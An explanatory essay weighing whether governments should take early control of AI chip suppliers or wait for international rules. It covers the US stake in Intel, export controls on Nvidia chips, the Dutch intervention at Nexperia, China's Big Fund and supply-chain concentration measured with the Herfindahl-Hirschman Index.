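# Whether governments should secure control over AI compute suppliers early or wait

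## The question and how AI chips are supplied

Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, which are supplied through a short chain of firms, a few of which have no real competitor. Governments that depend on AI, or fear what a rival might do with it, therefore have to choose between securing control over those firms early and waiting until the main powers agree on rules. In December 2026, the White House is weighing a government stake in Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, as Primack described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (2026). Congress is close to tightening limits on exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, Eastland reported for Bloomberg the same month. Talks between the United States and China have produced a dialogue but no rules on chips. The dialogue is meant for sharing testing methods and raising the alarm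 over serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The dispute is about compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Governments that want to control AI look to hardware in large part because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and pass it on. The most capable general-purpose models also need a lot of compute, often thousands of chips working together, though Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems perform impressively with far less.

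### One chip, from software to data centre

An Nvidia data-centre processor begins as a description of what the circuit should do. Engineers use electronic design automation software to turn that description into a layout of billions of transistors and to catch faults before anyone pays for a production run. Two American firms lead in this software, Synopsys first and Cadence close behind.

Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies manufacture them. Much of its hold on customers comes from software. Nvidia stated in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that more than half of its engineers work on software and that over 7.5 million developers use its tools, mainly CUDA, the platform for programming its chips. A customer who switches to another designer's chips may have to rewrite or replace some of the software those developers have built.

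A lithography machine, or scanner, then projects the layout as a pattern of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Chemical steps fix the pattern in place, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. ASML's engineers also maintain the scanners after the sale, so the pending American bills cover servicing as well as sales, as Eastland noted.

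The factory belongs to a foundry, a business that makes chips other firms have designed. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest, with a record 72.5 per cent of the contract market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Foundries label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, but the number is not the size of every feature on the chip. New generations arrive quickly and cost a lot. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process brought in 8 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 per cent the quarter before, and that the company spent $40.64 billion on plant and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of the year.

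An AI processor is of little use without memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory meets this need by stacking memory chips, wiring them together vertically and placing the stack right beside the processor, which gives data many paths and a short distance to travel. SK hynix of South Korea has led this market in recent years, ahead of Samsung and the American firm Micron. In 2026, Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership with SK hynix on next-generation memory.

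Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. The packaging plant usually sets them side by side on a thin base with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board. TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, so it often both makes the processor and assembles the finished part.

By this point, firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have contributed to the chip. No single government has all of them within its jurisdiction.

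The last stage of supply is delivery to data centres. Nvidia typically sells its processors inside larger systems, and one Blackwell design links 72 of them with 36 general-purpose processors in a liquid-cooled unit. Some go through server makers and distributors, which Nvidia lists among its direct customers. Cloud companies, of which Amazon is the largest, install the machines in very large numbers and rent out time on them, and many AI developers get their compute this way without owning a chip. The renter may be in a different country from the hardware. Chinese companies, for example, rent Nvidia capacity in Malaysia and Singapore. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* discusses a bill that would stop them. A government that controls only where chips go can therefore miss some of the people who use them.

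### What "early" and "wait" mean

A state acts early when it secures control over a supplier before rival states do and before any agreed rules exist. Control here means the power to decide what a supplier makes, who may buy it, or who owns the supplier. A state that restricts a supplier in response to a rival's restrictions has acted after that rival, but still before any agreed rules.

Whether a step is early also depends on which power the state takes. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so a stricter ban would extend an existing policy, whereas a government share in Nvidia would be new. Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*.

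Waiting means not taking control until the states that matter accept rules on compute, with some way to check and enforce them. A government that waits can still negotiate, prepare laws without bringing them into force, and find out who has how much compute. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to gather this information: requiring cloud companies and AI developers to report how much compute they use for training, and keeping an international register of AI chips. Both inform governments without restricting who may buy chips. Other measures in the same paper go further, such as physical limits on how many chips a buyer can link together, or hardware that lets an authority enforce rules remotely. A state that imposed those measures on foreign buyers without an international agreement would count as acting early.

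Some policies are hard to classify as either early action or waiting. A requirement that exported chips carry a location tracker gathers information, which fits with waiting, but a government may impose it to keep the chips away from a rival. Officials who grant licences case by case exercise control now, but they leave the next decision open, which a statute or a purchase of shares does not. Early action and waiting are best treated as two ends of a range, and a state can take different positions on that range for different suppliers.

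Waiting, as defined here, ends when the main powers agree on rules, which no state can bring about alone. A government that waits therefore needs some idea of what it will do if they never agree, or if they agree on rules too weak to enforce.

### The case for acting early

The argument for acting early has four premises that support one another. A government that doubts any of them has less reason to hurry.

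1. Compute suppliers matter greatly to national power. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over the bottlenecks of AI supply may give states and companies a structural power that does not come directly from military superiority. A government that can decide who receives the best chips has some say over who builds the most capable systems, and so over whatever wealth or military strength those systems bring.

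2. Control is available now and may not be later. One reason is commercial: a stage with a single supplier today may have three in ten years, and a hold on one of three is worth much less. Another is political. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which gives Republican leaders an incentive to write their own terms on chip exports into law before then, as The Business Times observed. A government may also find a firm easier to press when it is in trouble than after it has recovered.

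3. Early control brings a lasting lead. The usual reasoning is that advantages in AI compound. A state with more compute gets better systems sooner, and these earn money and speed up research, including research on the next chips, while a rival without the chips falls further back. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The premise requires a gap that stays open. If the rival could close it within a few years, acting first would have bought only a head start.

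4. A rival will take control if this state does not. Holding back would then fail to keep the suppliers free of state control, and would merely decide which state has it. The rival need not buy a company to do this. It could put pressure on the government of the country where the supplier sits, or offer the supplier a market too large to refuse.

Much of the urgency comes from the fourth claim. Someone who accepts that suppliers matter and that early control lasts, but sees no rival in a position to take control, could still favour securing it without rushing, unless the opportunity was about to close for some other reason.

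### The case for waiting

Those who favor waiting can accept that compute matters to national power today. Their argument depends on how little a government can know at this stage and on how other states will respond if it seeks control early.

1. Nobody yet knows which suppliers will matter. Progress in algorithms and hardware could shift the bottleneck, and Sastry and colleagues list such progress among the limits on governing AI through compute, together with narrow models that are dangerous but need little computing power. Marciniak notes that AI processors lose value quickly as more efficient generations replace them. Cheaper running costs, smaller models and open-weight releases (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) also lower some of the barriers to entry, although in Marciniak's view they do not remove the dependence on advanced chips.

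2. Acting is hard to undo. A government that waits can still act next year, while one that has bought a firm or passed a statute may find the step difficult to reverse. Economists call the worth of keeping a decision open until more is known its option value. The bills before Congress illustrate the point from both sides: The Business Times described them as turning export control from a bargaining chip into law that a future president could not trade away. Supporters count that permanence as the main attraction. To someone who thinks the policy may turn out to be mistaken, it is the main cost.

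3. Control that a state uses drives others to substitutes or retaliation. A buyer who has lost a supplier once, or expects to, has a reason to pay for a second source, even an inferior one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a version of this argument to Congress in December 2026: shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the Chinese technology company, a protected home market in which to build scale and refine its own chips. Huang's company has sales at stake, which is a reason for care with the source but does not settle the point. Sastry and colleagues, who have no chips to sell, also count evasion and decoupling, the separation of one country's supply chain from another's, among the responses that controls may provoke. Retaliation is a different danger, since a state under restriction may hold back goods that the chipmakers themselves need.

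4. Agreed rules would serve better than control by one state, and early grabs make such rules less likely. The premise joins a comparison to a prediction. The comparison is that rules which rivals accept would be cheaper to enforce and would leave fewer states with a motive to build around them. According to the prediction, a government that already holds a chokepoint sees less to gain from a bargain, while a government on the wrong side of it trusts the other less and, once it has built its own suppliers, needs a deal less as well. It is possible to accept the comparison and reject the prediction, on the view that a state bargains for better rules when it already has something to give up.

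## What it means for a state to control a supplier

A government can gain control over a compute supplier by owning part of the firm, by commanding it, by denying its products to chosen buyers, or by building new capacity at home. These powers let a state decide different things, though politicians tend to call them all control. Shares in Intel give a government a vote on who sits on the board but no say over a shipment to Shanghai, which it can stop by refusing an export licence. Some of these powers will also be much easier than others for a later government to give up.

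### Owning: the Intel stake

A state with most of a company's votes can choose the directors and, through them, the managers who decide what the company makes and whom it supplies. A state with a tenth of the votes usually cannot choose even one director unless other shareholders help. A golden share gives its holder a veto over listed decisions, however small the holding. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A state can use the veto to stop a company from doing something the terms cover, such as selling a plant, but not to make the company build one.

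Most of the money Washington has committed to such stakes went to Intel. The company designs and makes its own processors, and since 2021 it has also tried to make chips for other firms. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to pay it up to $7.8 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Intel would receive the money in stages, as its new factories reached agreed milestones. A separate programme, Secure Enclave, would fund the manufacture of chips for defence and intelligence work. In August 2025, after Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory money, the administration asked for shares in return for the rest.

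Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to the American securities regulator, sets out the terms. The government would pay $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in factory grants paid early and $3.2 billion in Secure Enclave money paid over time. It would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. Intel placed 158.7 million of the shares in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some of the payments never arrive, whatever the reason, the government still gets half of the shares left in escrow.

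The government's stake in Intel carries little formal say. Intel described it in a press release as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and follow the board's advice on other proposals. It may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, stop Intel from complying with it, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. Those exceptions protect the deal but give the government no control over what Intel makes or whom it sells to.

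Because of the voting clause, Intel's directors can count on almost a tenth of the votes in any contest over their own seats. Richard Paisner, a shareholder who is suing the directors and the Commerce Department, calls this a benefit that no other shareholder received (*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, 2026). He notes that Intel could have issued non-voting shares instead.

The part of the deal closest to control is a warrant that lets the government buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent before late August 2030. Intel can still sell the foundry, but at a cost to its other shareholders. By April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, or about $83 a share if that figure covers the whole holding. At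 that price, if the warrant had taken effect, the government could have bought the extra shares for about $15 billion less than their market value.

The government's stake in Intel gives it less control over what Intel builds than the agreement it replaced. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, the day the deal closed, lists the conditions the government gave up to get the shares. Intel no longer had to reach milestones before each payment, share the cash flow of very profitable projects with the department, or meet workforce requirements beyond those in ordinary law. The department also dropped its right to claw back the $2.2 billion it had already paid. Intel still may not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and it still accepts restrictions on expanding in certain foreign countries, doing research with certain foreign entities, and selling itself to prohibited buyers. But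 those limits come from the grant and would have applied without the shares.

Trump announced that the United States "now fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", in a post quoted by The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. The government does own the stake, but the contract appears to give it little control. The warrant and the bar on prohibited buyers affect who may own Intel, but nothing in the share agreement lets the government choose Intel's products or customers.

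In practice the government may have more sway than the contract gives it. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before the company announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, and Lutnick approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The call proves little by itself, since companies often consult large investors. Tan would also have had reason to keep Lutnick informed even if the government had owned no Intel shares, because Lutnick's department licenses chip exports.

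How the government got the stake is better evidence of its power. Trump publicly called on Tan to resign in early August 2025 over his ties to China, and met him at the White House on 11 August. Later that month a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to company notes described in *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026). Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes record that it found the proposed terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reject the charge of extortion and argue that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants. According to Primack, the board papers also show that the finance chief heard that the board should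 consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including with customers.

On either account, the US government's power over Intel in August 2025 came from money it had promised but not yet paid, and it owned no shares at the time.

The government could sell its stake fairly easily. The agreement barred any sale for the first year and now allows sales only through broad public offerings, so the government cannot pass a large block to a single buyer. Selling would not bring back the old grant conditions. A court could also undo the deal. Paisner argues that no law lets the government acquire shares in Intel and wants the shares cancelled, and Intel has warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration might find the transaction void. Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department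 moved the suit from a Delaware state court to federal court in April 2026. A judge is due to hear it on 10 December.

### Nvidia: influence without shares

Officials also helped decide who runs Nvidia, although the US government holds no stake in the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after acknowledging an affair with a Chinese technology executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang has told Congress he does not believe she worked for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*.

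CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* gives the most detailed account of the days between, drawing on US officials and others close to the talks. In the week before Huang's return, Nvidia's chair told investors that the company did not intend to bring him back. By the end of that week, the board was privately telling the White House that it was serious about reinstating him. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then spoke repeatedly with board members over the weekend. The board heard that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not see his return as a problem. It wanted the attorney general to confirm this himself, and he was willing to.

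Trump said afterwards that he had "convinced them", which claims more than the sequence of events supports. The board was already considering Huang's return, and investors plainly wanted it, as Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent on the day, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). Officials gave the board an assurance it could not get from anyone else, but it is unclear whether the board would have rehired him without it.

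That assurance was valuable because Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips abroad, and because federal investigators are examining possible export violations involving its products. Huang owns about 3.6 per cent of the company and, unlike some founders, has no special voting shares, so the decision belonged to the board, which officials could contact. The directors could still refuse, and no court would have enforced the president's wishes. Officials have this kind of influence only while the company needs something from them.

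The reported interest in a government stake in Nvidia is at an earlier stage. White House officials told Semafor that Trump's remarks should be taken seriously, but he had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and no size, structure or timing had emerged, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The Intel deal converted grants into shares, but Nvidia has no comparable grants, as The Business Times pointed out. Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about the law, including whether the government might be accused of insider trading.

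### Denying

An export control lets a state decide which foreign buyers may have a product and on what conditions. It can cover a type of chip, a whole country or a single customer. In late November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on a trade blacklist over accusations that it had passed Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said other agencies had wanted the listing "for months" but that "Commerce has the pen". A state's ability to block sales may therefore depend on how quickly one department acts. The listing also cannot bring back chips that a buyer has already received.

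A licensing office cannot make a supplier produce more, charge less or favour a particular domestic customer. Its power over foreign firms depends on whether they need something from its country or whether their governments agree to help.

A government can easily reverse a policy of denial, but supply may take months to recover. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a data-centre chip, to China, and by July it had decided to let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was because the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product. But Nvidia had cancelled orders, TSMC's factories were full, and making new H20s could take nine months once existing stock ran out, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*. The bills before Congress would make such a policy reversal harder.

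A state that can refuse a sale can also charge for allowing it. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China for permission to sell there, and the rate rose to 25 per cent for the more powerful H200 in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. The government gained a claim on Nvidia's income that resembles a dividend, without owning any shares.

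### Commanding: the Dutch order over Nexperia

Command is the legal power to tell a company what to do and punish it for refusing. The Defense Production Act, which the US Congress passed in 1950, gave presidents the power to make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Some laws go further and let a minister block a company's decisions or take over its management. Of the four powers, command gives a state the most direct say over production, and it can take effect within days. But courts may limit it. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it.

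Borders also limit a state's control over a supplier, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia in autumn 2025. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. It does not supply AI compute, but it has plants in both Europe and China, and Wingtech, a Chinese company, has owned it since 2018. At the end of September, the Dutch government cited national security and used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to give its economy minister the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. In October, an Amsterdam court hearing claims of mismanagement suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech.

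China responded that month by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in China. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported that Honda had to stop making some of its cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers. Beijing lifted the block after Trump met President Xi Jinping in late October. In November, the Dutch government gave up its control of the company, calling this a "show of goodwill".

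Nexperia remained split after the order was withdrawn. Its Chinese units had stopped taking instructions from its headquarters in Nijmegen in October 2025. Headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening bank accounts without permission, while the Chinese side accused headquarters of interrupting its wafer supply. The Chinese business has since been approving its own domestic wafer suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

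Dutch and Chinese courts have both intervened in the dispute. In February 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. In August, a court in Dongguan froze the stakes that Nexperia and its equipment arm hold in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, which blocks any sale or restructuring of them unless the court lifts the freeze. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). In November, the Amsterdam court also told Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional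 ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials whom the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or a minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so.

So far the Dutch courts have kept Wingtech from running Nexperia's European business, and Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90 per cent from a year earlier. But Nexperia says it has no control over its Chinese operations. The minister's order lasted less than two months, but the split it helped to cause between the European and Chinese operations may well outlast the lawsuits.

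A state that took control of an AI chip supplier would face the same problem wherever the firm relied on plants or parts abroad. ASML, for instance, assembles its EUV scanners in the Netherlands but gets their mirrors from Germany and their light sources from the United States. A Dutch minister could tell ASML what to do with a finished machine, but ASML could keep making more only if the German and US governments tolerated the order. Nexperia differs from ASML in that much of its own workforce and plant is in the country that objected.

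### Building

Subsidies let a state decide where new capacity goes. The state may also attach conditions that determine what the factory makes, when it must open and whether the owner may expand elsewhere. The CHIPS Act provided more than $52 billion for this purpose, and Intel's share supported projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. A state can also command a plant on its own soil later, which is a major advantage given what happened with Nexperia.

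Money cannot guarantee that the factory will work well or that anyone will want its output. Intel said in 2026 that it would seek more finance only if there was clear customer demand for its foundry services, according to Semafor, and its Ohio factory is behind schedule. A government can place orders itself, as the US government did with Secure Enclave, but defence orders are small beside what the big cloud companies buy. A foundry that has been losing money needs orders at least as much as grants, which may be why the hint in Intel's board papers about help with customers mattered.

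Building takes years and is the hardest of the four to undo. A government can use milestones to hold back later payments, but it cannot get back the time or most of the money spent on a half-built factory. But a new plant takes nothing away from a rival, so building seems the least likely of the early options to provoke retaliation.

### China's methods

China's government uses all four powers too, though it mixes owning with building more than the US government did before 2025. It combines the two mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which it set up in 2014. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in 2024. Its backers include the finance ministry and state-owned banks and companies. The fund buys shares in chip companies, including the foundry SMIC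 and the memory maker YMTC, and they use the money to expand.

By the tests applied to the Intel deal, a Big Fund stake gives the state a vote, a claim on any profit and some say over where capital goes. It does not give SMIC an EUV scanner, which ASML cannot sell to China without a Dutch licence. It also carries the risk of corruption that American critics now see in Washington's stakes. In 2022, China's anti-corruption authorities opened investigations into several people who had run the fund or its management company. The big difference between the two countries is that a company in China has fewer independent courts and shareholders to appeal to when officials ask for something, so the size of the state's holding is a poor guide to its power.

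Instructions to buyers have no close American equivalent. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Through such instructions, Beijing can control which foreign suppliers sell in China and steer customers who might have preferred Nvidia to domestic chipmakers, but it cannot improve the domestic chips. Officials can withdraw an instruction as quietly as they gave it, although a company that has already rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia.

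Officials often give these instructions as guidance, which leaves no published order to challenge. Companies comply because the same officials regulate the rest of their business. Nvidia's directors were in a milder version of this position in November 2026, when they wanted to know what the administration would say about Huang before they acted.

In the Nexperia dispute, China used its power over the company's operations on Chinese territory, without needing to own any part of the company. It denied Nexperia's Chinese-made chips to foreign buyers, and a Chinese court later froze the shares in the company's local units.

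### The owner as regulator

Critics of state ownership most often object that the same government sets the rules for the company and its rivals. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has a personal stake in the teams. The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026) says Washington may now be Intel's regulator, grant provider, defence customer and shareholder. In August 2025 Intel warned its investors that the government's legal powers, together with its shares, might limit the deals Intel could make, and that foreign governments might treat the company differently. Intel earned 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States.

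Critics worry about unfairness to rivals and bad decisions inside the firm. *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, argues that a government stake in one company puts others with more promise at a disadvantage. Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, expects a company under such pressure to choose what suits politicians over what suits the business. Both are predictions about incentives. DeHaven gave CBS News no example of a licence or contract that officials had awarded because of the Intel shares, and the stake is little more than a year old.

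The conflict would be sharpest over exports. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also decides which chips may go to China. If it also held Nvidia shares, refusing a licence on security grounds would lower the value of a public asset, and any licence it granted would look like a decision to make money. The 25 per cent charge on H200 sales already creates some of this conflict, and Trump's personal holding of tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares adds to it. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest.

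One reply is that taxpayers deserve something for their money. Fortune (2025) quoted Lutnick as saying that "America should get the benefit of the bargain", and by August 2026 the Intel shares had returned 375 per cent. If the government was going to pay the grants anyway, it is better off with shares than without them. This is a fair point about value, but it leaves out what the grants were meant to buy. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter to Lutnick complaining that Intel had received billions "with no meaningful strings attached", and the milestones that the department gave up support that complaint. The profit also doesn't answer DeHaven's objection, because the government, as referee, has more to lose when its holding is worth more.

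Supporters can also argue that the state sometimes has to rescue capacity that private investors will not pay for. The usual precedent is General Motors, which was close to bankruptcy when the government put in nearly $50 billion for about 60 per cent of the company. The government later sold its stake at a loss of roughly $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025), but the carmaker survived. The case for rescuing Intel was weaker. Intel had lost $16.6 billion in a single quarter of 2024 and badly wanted cash, but The D&O Diary notes that it faced neither insolvency nor a liquidity crisis. The deal brought forward money that Intel had already won and added no new public funds. A year later Intel could plan a share sale of $15 billion or more without the government taking part. The share price does not show whether the stake restored investors' confidence, as supporters may claim, or was never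 needed, as sceptics may say.

Both replies rely on the stake being passive, since a shareholder who stays out of the company's business has less opportunity to misuse the role. But the more passive the stake, the less it helps a government that wants control. Neither reply would apply easily to Nvidia, which has no unpaid grants to convert and needs no rescue. The government would have to pay roughly the market price, or get the shares in exchange for favourable treatment that only a regulator can give.

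## Supplier concentration and the leverage it gives

Control over a supplier gives a government the most leverage when the supplier's customers cannot buy elsewhere. Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares. It ranges from close to zero, for a market of very many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. If one firm has 90 per cent of a market and another has 10 per cent, the index is 8,100 plus 100, or 8,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 1.2 in this case. The second firm adds little to the score because squaring gives most of the weight to the largest shares.

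American regulators use the index to judge mergers and count a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The economist Albert Hirschman was thinking about power between states when he devised it in 1945 to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners, as *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) recounts.

### Scores along the supply chain

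Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the stages of AI supply on this one scale, from finished models back to minerals.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the most capable AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
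| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Akimitsu squared the published market shares of the suppliers named in each source and left out any unnamed remainder. The scores are therefore minimums, and packaging gets 8,100 instead of the 8,200 in the example above.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its sources vary in quality. The gallium figure is an official one from the US Geological Survey. The model figure comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. The cloud figure measures revenue because nobody publishes installed capacity. Market-research firms supplied the memory and packaging shares. The memory score is at least internally consistent, since shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would give exactly 4,174. Focus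 Taiwan put TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market at 72.5 per cent. That figure includes older chips and is weak evidence about packaging, so it is compatible with the 90 per cent figure but doesn't confirm it. The lithography figure is the most reliable, because only ASML sells EUV scanners.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steadily from models back towards raw materials. That is roughly right, but copper mining scores only 1,206, below cloud services, and no mineral scores higher than lithography.

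The table also mixes firms with countries. A merger regulator cares how many firms compete, but a government worried about being cut off cares how many other governments could do it. A market can satisfy the regulator and still leave its customers dependent on one or two governments. The three largest cloud companies are all American, and counting them as one supplier raises the cloud score from 1,410 to almost 4,000. SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so high-bandwidth memory would score roughly 6,600 by country. For the organisations that develop the most capable models, Akimitsu puts the index at around 490 by firm in 2025 and, provisionally, at over 5,500 by country in 2026. The country figure is so much higher because nearly all of these organisations are American or Chinese.

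### Paying more or going without

A seller with no competitors can raise its price, but for some inputs this would barely affect buyers. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium, a tenfold rise in the price of gallium raises the chip's cost to $10,009. But without gallium, the chip can't be made at all. The danger is therefore losing the input, and a state that wants to apply pressure will achieve more by requiring export licences than by taxing exports.

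This reasoning holds for minerals, which are a tiny part of a chip's cost. It is weaker for memory and packaging, which are substantial products themselves, and for electricity, the largest running cost of an AI model.

Akimitsu also tests whether geology explains why one country dominates so many minerals by scoring reserves, mining and refining separately. For graphite, the index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for refining. It rises in the same order for rare earths, cobalt and copper. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt.

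Gallium has no ore of its own, but refineries can recover it as a by-product when they turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all used to produce gallium, and each stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

Most of this concentration comes from decisions about where to build refineries, and other countries could build their own. Geology still matters, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo holds half the world's cobalt reserves and China holds about half its rare earth reserves. Building new refining capacity is also slow. A private firm has little reason to open a refinery if the dominant producer can cut prices until the newcomer fails, which is why Akimitsu favours guaranteed purchases or a minimum price. A state that dominates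 refining has leverage for about as long as it takes others to get new plants running.

### From a central position to pressure

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how a government can use business networks to get concessions from another state, a process that market share alone does not explain. Businesses build international networks to save money, and newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Even customers who dislike a hub find it hard to leave, because an alternative is of little use until many others move too. A state with legal authority over the hub can then use the commercial arrangement for political ends.

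A state that controls a hub in a network can gain leverage by cutting others off or penalising their use of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. In compute, an export licensing office has some of both powers, because it can refuse a sale and it learns from applications who is trying to buy what.

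Farrell and Newman argued that lopsided networks stay lopsided, at least in the short to medium term. They were disputing an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that trade makes states vulnerable to each other and that such networks even out as new links form. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result of this lasting imbalance as a bargaining advantage, which is close to what leverage means here.

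A hub on its territory gives a state leverage only if the state also has jurisdiction over the firm and domestic laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman compared two networks to show this. In financial messaging, which runs through the Belgian cooperative SWIFT, the United States and its European allies could gather information and exclude a target, provided they agreed. On the internet, the United States could get information from American companies on its own, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off. For chips, the United States does have a law that lets it make this demand, and has used it since 2022.

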